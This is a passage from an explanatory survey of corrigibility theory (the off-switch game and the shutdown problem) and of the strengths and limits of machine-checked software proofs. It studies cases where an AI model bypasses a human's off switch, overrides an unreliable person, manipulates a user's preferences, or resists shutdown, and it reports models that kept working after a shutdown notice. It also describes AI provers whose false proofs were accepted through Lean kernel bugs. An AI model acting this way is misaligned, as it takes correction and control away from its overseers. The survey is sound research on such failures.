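The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering a single action, whose value to the human is *U*. It does not know *U*, but it has a probability for each possible value. It can do one of three things:

- Act at once and bypass the human, which is worth *U*.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

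The robot's payoff is the human's payoff, so it gains nothing from staying on as such. A rational human allows the action when *U* is zero or more and switches the robot off when *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(*U*, 0), the larger of *U* and 0. The proof takes three steps:

1. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0.
2. The same must be true on average, so E[max(*U*, 0)] is at least E[*U*] and at least 0, where E means the average over the robot's probabilities.
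3. Hence E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0). The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of the robot's best alternative.

If the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, while waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Even a robot that is 99 percent sure of +10 does slightly better by waiting (9.9) than by acting (9.8).

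The human's decision helps because it depends on *U*. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of *U*, waiting would be worth half of 2, and the robot would do better to act. Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent corrigible by adjusting its utility function, the formula that assigns a value to each outcome, but could at best make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot a positive reason to wait by having it treat the switch as a source of information.

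### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This exceeds 2, the value of acting, only if *e* is below 0.4, which is also the chance that the robot's own best guess is wrong. As long as the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only to a human who is less likely to be mistaken than it is, whatever the probability of +10.

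A robot that is certain of *U* therefore never defers to a fallible human. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting gives 10 and waiting gives 10 − 10*e*. If it is sure that the action is worth −10, it does better to switch itself off than to risk a mistaken approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

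They also consider a more realistic human, who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The chance that this person allows the action is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12 percent of the time and an action worth 1 about 45 percent of the time. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

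σ² × (average rate at which the chance of approval rises with *U*) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on *U*, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

A designer could exploit this by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, but that can make the robot less valuable. Suppose the evidence supports a 99 percent chance of +10, the human errs 10 percent of the time, and the designer sets the robot's belief at 60 percent. The robot waits, even though on the evidence waiting is worth 8.9 and acting is worth 9.8. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its value more when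 it had more actions to choose from.

The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide for itself. Waiting must also not reduce the payoff. In the first example, a robot facing a perfectly rational human would act at once if waiting reduced the payoff by more than 4.

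### Does the machine want to know?

Neth makes two objections to the proof. The first concerns its resemblance to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information before a decision never makes the expected result worse. The theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that future machines will meet either condition.

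Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Because evidence can mislead, an agent that follows such a theory may prefer not to learn. Designers might reply that they will build machines that maximize expected utility instead, but Neth answers that many people are sensitive to risk and may want machines that share this attitude. Correct updating is also computationally very hard, so a real machine will at best approximate it. If a machine gives any probability to updating wrongly, it should sometimes refuse free information.

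This objection applies only if the robot still decides what to do after it hears the answer. If a "no" cuts the power, waiting for a rational human gives max(*U*, 0) in every case, so even a robot that considers only the worst case loses nothing by waiting. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that it matters whether the human's answer takes effect automatically.

The second objection is more damaging because it holds even if the robot is an ideal reasoner. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects her real preference, asking her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90 percent chance that she wants the hotel, and its average value when she does is 45.

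But Rob may mishear Alice, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking and obeying is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent, Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident.

Rob still values information here, so valuing information does not guarantee obedience. At an error rate of 2 percent, asking and obeying is worth 39.7, while asking and then deciding for himself is worth 40. If Alice said no, Rob would conclude that she probably did not mean it and book the hotel.

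Neth grants that a machine with good reasons for its confidence should sometimes overrule an unreliable person, as the car overrules the toddler, provided that the machine started with reasonable probabilities. But suppose a robot believes there is a 95 percent chance of +10 when the right figure is 60 percent, and the human errs 10 percent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it acts. With the correct probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.

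The proof was attractive because it seemed to free designers from specifying human preferences correctly. But if people can send misleading signals, designers must instead give the machine the right initial probabilities about those preferences, which Neth thinks is probably just as hard. The theorem is still correct, but its assumptions now include what the machine believes. Neth accepts that machines might defer most of the time, but notes that a single failure could be irreversible and doubts that failures would be extremely rare.

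### Private information

Even a perfectly rational human who never sends a misleading signal may know less than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to cover this. Their main example is an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. These are the payoffs, for both of them, if the code runs:

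| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and says no, while a user with version 2.0 faces an average payoff of +2 and says yes. The overall expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval only when the code is modern. Users then know that a request for approval means the code is modern, so those with version 1.0 refuse and those with version 2.0 agree. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do without talking to each other, and it requires the assistant to bypass the user half the time. A quarter of the time, the assistant runs code that a fully informed user would have stopped.

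Garber and colleagues prove that the original result still holds if the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. The machine can then always defer without loss. This condition holds in the 2016 game, where only the human has private information. If instead the machine has all of the human's information, it never needs to defer.

Full disclosure restores deference. If the assistant can say which kind of code it has, the user can make every decision, and the expected payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But partial disclosure can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one additional message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the user more information can also reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the user knows only the first digit of the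 version number, but runs one of the two kinds of code without asking when the user knows the full number.

Bypassing the switch here gives the user the highest possible payoff, so one could argue that it is harmless. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff in a model may not capture everything the user cares about. A user might accept a lower payoff to keep the right to decide. They leave open how often examples like theirs occur in practice. Still, the assumption they expose is demanding, because people would most need an off switch for a machine that knows things they do not.

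### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi (2025) responds in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* by putting deference into the machine's goals instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The machine should meet five criteria adapted from Soares and colleagues: shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not try to cause its own shutdown, build only successors that behave the same way, and otherwise pursue its task.

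The machine's reward is a weighted sum of five scores. The weights in this table are one choice that satisfies Nayebi's conditions when the task score lies between −1 and 1 and any irreversible step incurs the full penalty.

| What the score rewards | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | −1 or 1 | 7 |
| Keeping the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Telling the truth | −1 or 1 | 4 |
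| Avoiding irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 3 |
| Doing the task well | −1 to 1 | 1 |

Nayebi's first theorem is that, in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. Subject to that, it does the task as well as possible. In the proof, waiting scores 7 on the first line, where acting or switching off scores −7, a gain of 14. Waiting could lose at most 13 elsewhere (8 on truth, 3 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task), so it always scores higher overall. Similar comparisons rule out lying and irreversible steps.

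This argument does not depend on the human's reliability or knowledge, so misleading signals and private information cannot undermine it. But it succeeds because the reward for waiting outweighs everything else, so the result does little to explain why a machine would have such a reward. The difficulty is then in training, where each score needs a proxy, as answer quality did in the reward models of the previous section. For truthfulness, for instance, Nayebi suggests tests of factual accuracy, and notes that the available measures of truthfulness and impact work for short chats but not yet for agents that use tools for hours.

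A second theorem allows for errors in training. With the weights above, the chance of acting without approval, lying or taking an irreversible step is at most

(1 + 1/3 + 1) × (planning error + 4 × reward error).

If both errors are 0.01, this is about 12 percent. Nayebi's abstract describes the scores as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average. But the theorem requires a limit on the largest reward error in any possible situation, and no finite test can establish that limit, as is also true of reward models.

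#### More than one round

The guarantee becomes much weaker when the machine plans ahead. The machine then also counts rewards from later rounds, multiplied by a discount factor for each round of delay. With a factor of 0.5, a reward two rounds away counts a quarter as much as one now. The more these later rewards count, the more the machine might gain by skipping approval in the current round. The proof therefore requires safe behaviour to win by margins larger than everything the machine could gain later.

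Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for discount factors up to one third. The actual limit is lower, because the weights must also decrease from the first score to the last. The weight on irreversible effects must exceed a multiple of the sum of all the weights, but three of those weights are larger than it is, so the discount factor must be below one ninth. At one ninth, a reward three rounds away counts for 1/729 of its value. For higher discount factors, Nayebi relies on capping the rewards.

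The theorem's guarantee that people will benefit over many rounds is even weaker. It holds only if every safe round delivers at least the maximum possible task reward and there is no error.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every machine and environment, whether the machine will ever violate corrigibility. One could build a machine that misbehaves if and only if some other program finishes running, and no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will finish. The result matters if an attacker may have altered the machine. It does not rule out proving that a particular machine is safe, and Nayebi shows that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

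### Theorems pointing the other way

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that suggest competent agents will often interfere with a shutdown button. The theorems concern an agent that knows about the button and can make people more or less likely to press it. Saying that the agent prefers something here means only that it behaves as if it did.

The first theorem is that an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. For example, if interfering lowers the chance of a press from 50 percent to 10 percent, the first agent will interfere because that makes its preferred outcome more likely. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent thinks one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and does not mind tampering with the button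 as such.

The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference about whether the button is pressed. For example, an agent that discovers facts might prefer more facts to fewer when comparing runs of the same length. If it can discover between 0 and 5 facts in a short run that ends in shutdown, and between 0 and 5 in a long run, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. Thornley shows that an agent with consistent and complete preferences can be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 pairs. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

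The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent would rather find 6 facts today and 6 tomorrow than find 6 today and then shut down. If it is patient enough to prefer 5 today and 8 tomorrow to 6 on each day, it must also prefer 5 today and 8 tomorrow to 6 today and then shutdown. It will therefore give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, and patience makes an agent more useful. Nayebi's proof has a similar problem because it works only for very impatient machines.

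These theorems do not contradict the off-switch proof. In the setting of Thornley's first theorem, interfering changes the chance of a press but not what will happen if the button stays unpressed. In the off-switch game, an unpressed button after waiting means that a rational human has approved the action, so the robot can expect 10, compared with only 2 if it bypasses the human. That difference gives the robot a reason to wait.

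*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, draws on Thornley's theorems for a trade-off between usefulness and shutdown. It also warns that technical feasibility limits what regulators can require, just as no rule can make a train stop faster than the physics of braking allows.

#### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley's results do not show how a machine would respond to a request. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it than not, but it may prefer to obey when its owner tells it to drop it. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked.

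Thorstad gives two reasons for this. First, the request is evidence that continuing would have bad consequences, which is the reasoning of the off-switch game. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes would mind tampering with the button after a request, contrary to one of Thornley's conditions. Thornley argues that it is hard to build machines that always do what people want, but Thorstad replies that this is far from showing that the machines would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

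How strongly the request counts as evidence depends on the machine's beliefs, as in Neth's second objection. Take a robot that puts a 95 percent chance on +10 and a 5 percent chance on −10, with a human who errs 10 percent of the time. After a request to stop, it will still think the action is good with probability

(0.95 × 0.1)/(0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68,

so it has a reason to continue. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead, the remaining 32 percent chance would easily be enough to make it stop. Thorstad's argument is therefore most persuasive for catastrophes, but only if the machine regards them as catastrophes too.

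Thorstad claims only that the case for expecting machines to resist shutdown needs further premises, not that machines will comply. In the tests Thorstad reviews, some current models kept working after notice of a shutdown, but clearer instructions greatly reduced this.

#### The price of a cure

An agent that never interferes with the button must violate at least one of the conditions in Thornley's theorems, so the theorems also help to narrow the search for a solution. Thornley (2025) calls this approach constructive decision theory, which uses simple formal conditions from philosophy and economics to design artificial agents. One proposal is to give up completeness, so that the agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. It then has no reason to use resources to prolong a run.

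Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents in this way to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button makes the game last longer. The agents learned to choose the game's length almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that this can sacrifice a lot of reward. Suppose a short game yields one coin and a long one 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100, while an agent trained this way presses it half the time and averages 50.5.

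Both agents get the maximum score for "Usefulness" as Cullen and colleagues define it, because the measure compares each agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. Cullen and colleagues recognize that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. A developer who reported the score without the definition would be relying on a false premise about what it measures. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely machines are to resist shutdown, and Thornley and Thorstad disagree about that.

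### From deference to control

In the original game, the human does not control the robot in the way an operator controls an ordinary machine. The robot chooses what to propose, and the human can only allow or block it. Even that veto is conditional, because the robot stops waiting for the human's decision once it judges that the human is more likely than it is to be wrong.

Nayebi's machine always waits, but that does not ensure a good outcome. In one of Nayebi's examples, the proposed action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the person approves every request. The machine meets every single-round criterion of corrigibility, yet the result is the worse of the two outcomes. Conversely, a machine can disable its switch and then do something beneficial, so corrigibility and benefit are logically independent.

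In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) treat a shutdown problem as solved when the human's expected utility is not negative. As Nayebi reports, they prove that three conditions are enough for this: the machine obeys a request to shut down, the human makes that request whenever the available evidence suggests that continuing would be worse, and immediate shutdown is itself safe on average. Only the first concerns the machine's willingness to defer. The second is hard to meet if a busy person has to approve every step, or if the machine leaves out facts that matter. The third can fail when the machine is in the middle of a task such as flying an aircraft.

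Carey and Everitt also distinguish the machine's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which must include any subagents the machine has created. Obeying achieves little if the machine stops but leaves copies of itself running.

A machine could also defer to people's wishes while changing those wishes. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might alter what Alice wants, and that Rob may have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. Alice would then sincerely approve his proposals, and each approval would count as a success under the theorem.

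Finally, the robot may harm someone other than the person with the switch. The game has one human, and *U* is the value to that human alone. If an action is worth 10 to its operator and −100 to the neighbours, a rational operator allows it, and a perfectly deferential robot carries it out.

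## Verified software: what machine-checked proofs have and have not prevented

The off-switch theorems are about simplified players, so anyone who relies on them has to argue that a real machine resembles the robot in the game. Software engineers, by contrast, can prove theorems about the actual program that a computer runs. Some of the properties proved this way have held under attack, and when verified systems have failed, investigators could usually identify which of the proof's assumptions was false.

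### What it takes to verify a program

Suppose a program reads a list of numbers and returns the largest. It stores the first number as *best*, and whenever it meets a larger one, it stores that instead. Testers could run it on a thousand lists and still miss the one on which it fails. Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, a formal statement of what the program must or must not do. Here the specification could have two conditions, for every non-empty list:

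- The result is at least as large as every number in the list.
- The result is one of the numbers in the list.

The proof follows the program through the list:

1. After the program has read one number, *best* is the largest so far.
2. If *best* is the largest after *k* numbers, it is also the largest after *k* + 1, because the program replaces it exactly when the next number is larger.
3. At the end of the list, however long, *best* is therefore the largest number. It is also in the list, because the program only stores numbers it has read.

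Proofs about real programs can run to millions of lines, which nobody could read reliably. Engineers therefore write them in a formal language and give them to a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Rocq and Lean are two widely used checkers. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proofs are an ideal task for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

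A verified program still depends on a trusted base, meaning the software, hardware and assumptions that the proof relies on but does not check. In the example, this includes the checker, the computer it runs on, and a mathematical model of how the program executes. Engineers who verify source code must also trust the compiler to translate it correctly into the machine code that the processor runs.

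A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but someone still has to judge whether the specification is the right one. Suppose a program is meant to return the largest number in a list, and its specification has two conditions: the result must be at least as large as every number in the list, and it must appear in the list. Without the second condition, a program that returned the largest number plus one would pass. A program that never finished would pass even with both conditions, because they restrict only the results it returns. Engineers call a requirement that something bad never happens a safety property and a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property, and a proof of one does not establish the other.

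### seL4, a helicopter and a compiler

In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the C code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, does only what its specification allows. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so an error there can undermine everything else. The proof rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

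The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and some hand-written assembly code were correct. Later proofs removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. They also showed that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing data without permission, but they did not cover leaks through the timing of operations.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 in practice in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. At the start, professional attackers took over an ordinary quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software with verified components and others written in languages that rule out common errors, and the attackers could no longer break in. The programme also put seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. The attackers started with full control of one compartment of the helicopter's onboard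 computer but could not reach the flight controls from it.

An attack that fails within a limited time does not show that every attack would fail. The engineers had also changed much more than the kernel, so the result does not isolate the proofs' contribution. But the kernel's proofs were about keeping the compartments apart, and the attackers had every incentive to find an exception.

Tests of the C compiler CompCert come closer to isolating the effect of a proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. In a 2011 study, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues ran randomly generated programs through many C compilers and found errors in every one. The errors in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover. After about six processor-years of testing, they had found none in its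 verified core, though they had found many in the corresponding parts of other compilers.

### A claim no wider than its proof

Until recently, proofs like seL4's were too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

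The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by fuzzing, which means running the code on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The verification project turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, so Claude had to prove that no input of the permitted size would crash the test program. Fuzzing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

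EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope of the guarantees: they hold "for inputs under 64 MB within a modeled RISC-V and Linux environment". RISC-V is a family of processor designs. The conditions are easy to list:

- The proofs cover 239 specified entry points, which need not include every function in the libraries.
- The test programs are single-threaded, meaning that they do one thing at a time. An error that arises only when two parts of a program run at once is outside the proof.
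- The input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- The proofs concern machine code for RISC-V. Someone who compiles the same library for an Intel processor gets different machine code, to which the theorem does not apply.
- The program must not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own internal checks. It may still return a wrong answer.

A developer who repeats these conditions promises little more than the theorem proves, but shortening them to "this library is secure" requires further premises, such as that attackers cannot do harm with a wrong answer.

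Trying to prove the libraries correct also exposed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. Such an overflow can let an attacker write into memory that the program uses for something else. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq.

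### Failures around valid proofs

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. Such systems run on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine fails. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

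Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, which could therefore accept incorrect programs. The researchers found none in the verified protocols, the rules the computers follow to stay consistent.

Chapar had a serious bug even though its proof was correct. The proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but the system sent messages by a method that allows duplicates. A duplicate could break the consistency that the proof was supposed to guarantee. This failure of the modelling premise led the researchers to build a tool that tests the places where verified and unverified code meet. The tool could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

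Another failure that year affected most Wi-Fi devices. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, researchers had proved by hand, in a formal logic, that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens later found that an attacker could trick a device into reinstalling a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key reset a counter whose values must never repeat with the same key, and the repeated values let an attacker decrypt some of the traffic.

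The attacker never learned the key or impersonated either side, so both proved properties still held. The harm arose when a device installed the key, a step the proof did not cover. Machine-checking the same theorem would not have prevented this, because the theorem was true. The promise that people's traffic was private failed because the boundary premise did not hold. Vendors fixed the flaw by making devices refuse to reinstall a key, and researchers could include installation in later proofs.

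### An operating system down to the machine code

Proving more of the system is one way to shrink the unverified layer. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, did this for xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. They verified the bytes of the compiled kernel, so they did not have to trust the compiler. AI agents wrote most of the proofs, while the two researchers designed the approach. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. The ratio for seL4 was 23, although the two projects proved different things.

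The main theorem describes what appears on the screen. If the user types a command to print "hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a stated list of errors. The theorem holds for eight processor cores running at once, for any order of events, and across power failures at any moment. Proving this simple statement required showing that the kernel starts up correctly, manages memory, handles interrupts and recovers its files.

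The proof work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also exposed a bug in the formal model of the processor, which came from RISC-V International, the body that maintains the standard, and one in a tool that translates this model into Lean. The processor model is part of the proof's trusted base, so if the model is wrong, the kernel proof is still valid but applies to a different processor from the intended one.

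The theorem is a safety property, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran xv6 in an emulator and confirmed that it does print the words. They did not prove that every program keeps making progress, or that one program cannot leak data to another. They say they proved this precise theorem, not a vague claim that xv6 is "correct or bug-free".

Other projects have also moved to verifying machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs. The same method works whatever compiler or programming language the developers used.

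### Mistakes in the specification

Proving more of the system does not help if the specification is wrong, and recent audits show how often this happens. CLEVER is a benchmark that tests whether AI models can write verified programs. It contains 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written formal specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used three AI agents to audit the benchmark and found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 entries. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 13 further entries, the English description had another reasonable reading.

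Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five other Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their tools flagged 4,833 possible faults, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. These counts include copies of the same problem, so they do not give an error rate.

Some of the faults come from Lean's arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose a bank's engineer specifies that an account must never go below zero, and uses natural numbers to define the new balance as the old balance minus the withdrawal. The theorem that the balance never goes below zero is then true even if a customer with $2 withdraws $3, so it does not protect the bank from overdrafts.

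Other specifications start from impossible assumptions. One problem about repeating sequences assumed that a sequence had a certain period and that no smaller number was also a period. But the definition allowed a period of zero, which every sequence has, so the assumptions could never hold. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a solver could prove the conclusion without doing the problem.

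On CLEVER's small exercises, the agents wrote arguably valid specifications for up to 98.8 percent of entries, though this figure relies largely on their own judgement. They did much worse on real software. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on fixing 500 reported problems in existing programs. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every test were still wrong for some input. Giving the agent a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85 to 95 percent. When it wrote its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit.

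Most of the failures resembled the missing condition in the largest-number example. In one task, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram because it drew the frame in the wrong place. A specification could require every point to lie inside the frame, but an enormous frame would satisfy that, so the specification must also require each side of the frame to touch a point. Ma and colleagues accept that no proof can establish that a specification matches what someone informally wants, so they test specifications by trying to construct wrong programs that satisfy them.

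Translating between prose and formal language causes a related problem. OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, along with a version checked in Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This casts no doubt on the formal theorem, but it means the Lean check is not evidence that the written argument is correct. Likewise, when a company publishes a plain-language account of its verified software, the verification does not by itself show that the account is accurate.

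### Errors in the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI and accepted by the proof assistant Lean. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody had found a counterexample. The disproof was invalid, and Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs.

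*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of certain complex definitions. Someone could hide a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced a disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

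The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker used to confirm Lean's results. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a critique of Lean's design, took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura, however, reports that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the Lean bug was reported, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. De Moura also reports that when OpenAI's Daniel Selsam then used an AI system to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, nanoda caught every one he found.

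Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a text-handling bug in Lean that made a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem appear checked. Lean's developers have also fixed this bug.

By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and wrote a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still affect con-leche, so the developers made a second version in another language, Rust. A false proof would now have to get past several programs with different weaknesses.

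### Does automation only move the trust?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have opposed program verification since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a proof through a social process of reading, discussing, simplifying and using it. They said nobody would do that for a long, dull proof about a program. DeMillo and Lipton renew the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in one day.

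DeMillo and Lipton ask who checks the definitions. In 1750, Euler stated that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a solid shaped like a picture frame, the result is 0. Euler had not thought to exclude solids with holes, and mathematicians took another century to find a definition that fits the formula. An AI system could likewise write a flawless proof about the wrong definition. DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the checker. Anyone who trusts Lean must trust its kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, and the operating system underneath. As more proofs rely on shared libraries, one undetected error in a library could undermine all of them.

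The bugs of 2026 show that these worries are realistic. AI adds another worry, because developers often train models by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts, whether or not they are valid. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that Lean appeared to accept only because of a bug. Kleppmann's argument therefore holds only if the checker can withstand a determined search for its weaknesses. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's papers, some of which came with Lean code. A successful check is important evidence, but AI-written code needs further tests before anyone relies on it.

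Supporters of verification can answer that a proof reduces how much people have to trust. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to verify the security of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor model. Reviewing those trusted lines is hard work, but experts can do it, and other projects can reuse the processor model.

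The remaining errors are also easier to find than errors in most human judgements. If a checker accepts a proof of a contradiction, something is wrong with the checker, and anyone can rerun the proof to confirm this. The investigation traced nanoda's failure to a separate mistake, although DeMillo and Lipton attribute it to blind spots shared with Lean. By contrast, nobody established why Amsterdam's welfare model changed the direction of its bias.

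Still, Kumar's result attracted scrutiny because it would have been sensational if true. A false lemma deep inside a proof about a file format might go unnoticed for years. Supporters also have no comparable answer about specifications, since a checker cannot determine what people want. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, agree in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the specification, model and assumptions.

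The complaint that nobody will learn anything from a machine-written proof matters more for mathematics than for software. A student may want to know why a theorem is true, but someone who opens an XML file only needs to know that it cannot take over their computer.

### Why memory safety transfers better than fairness

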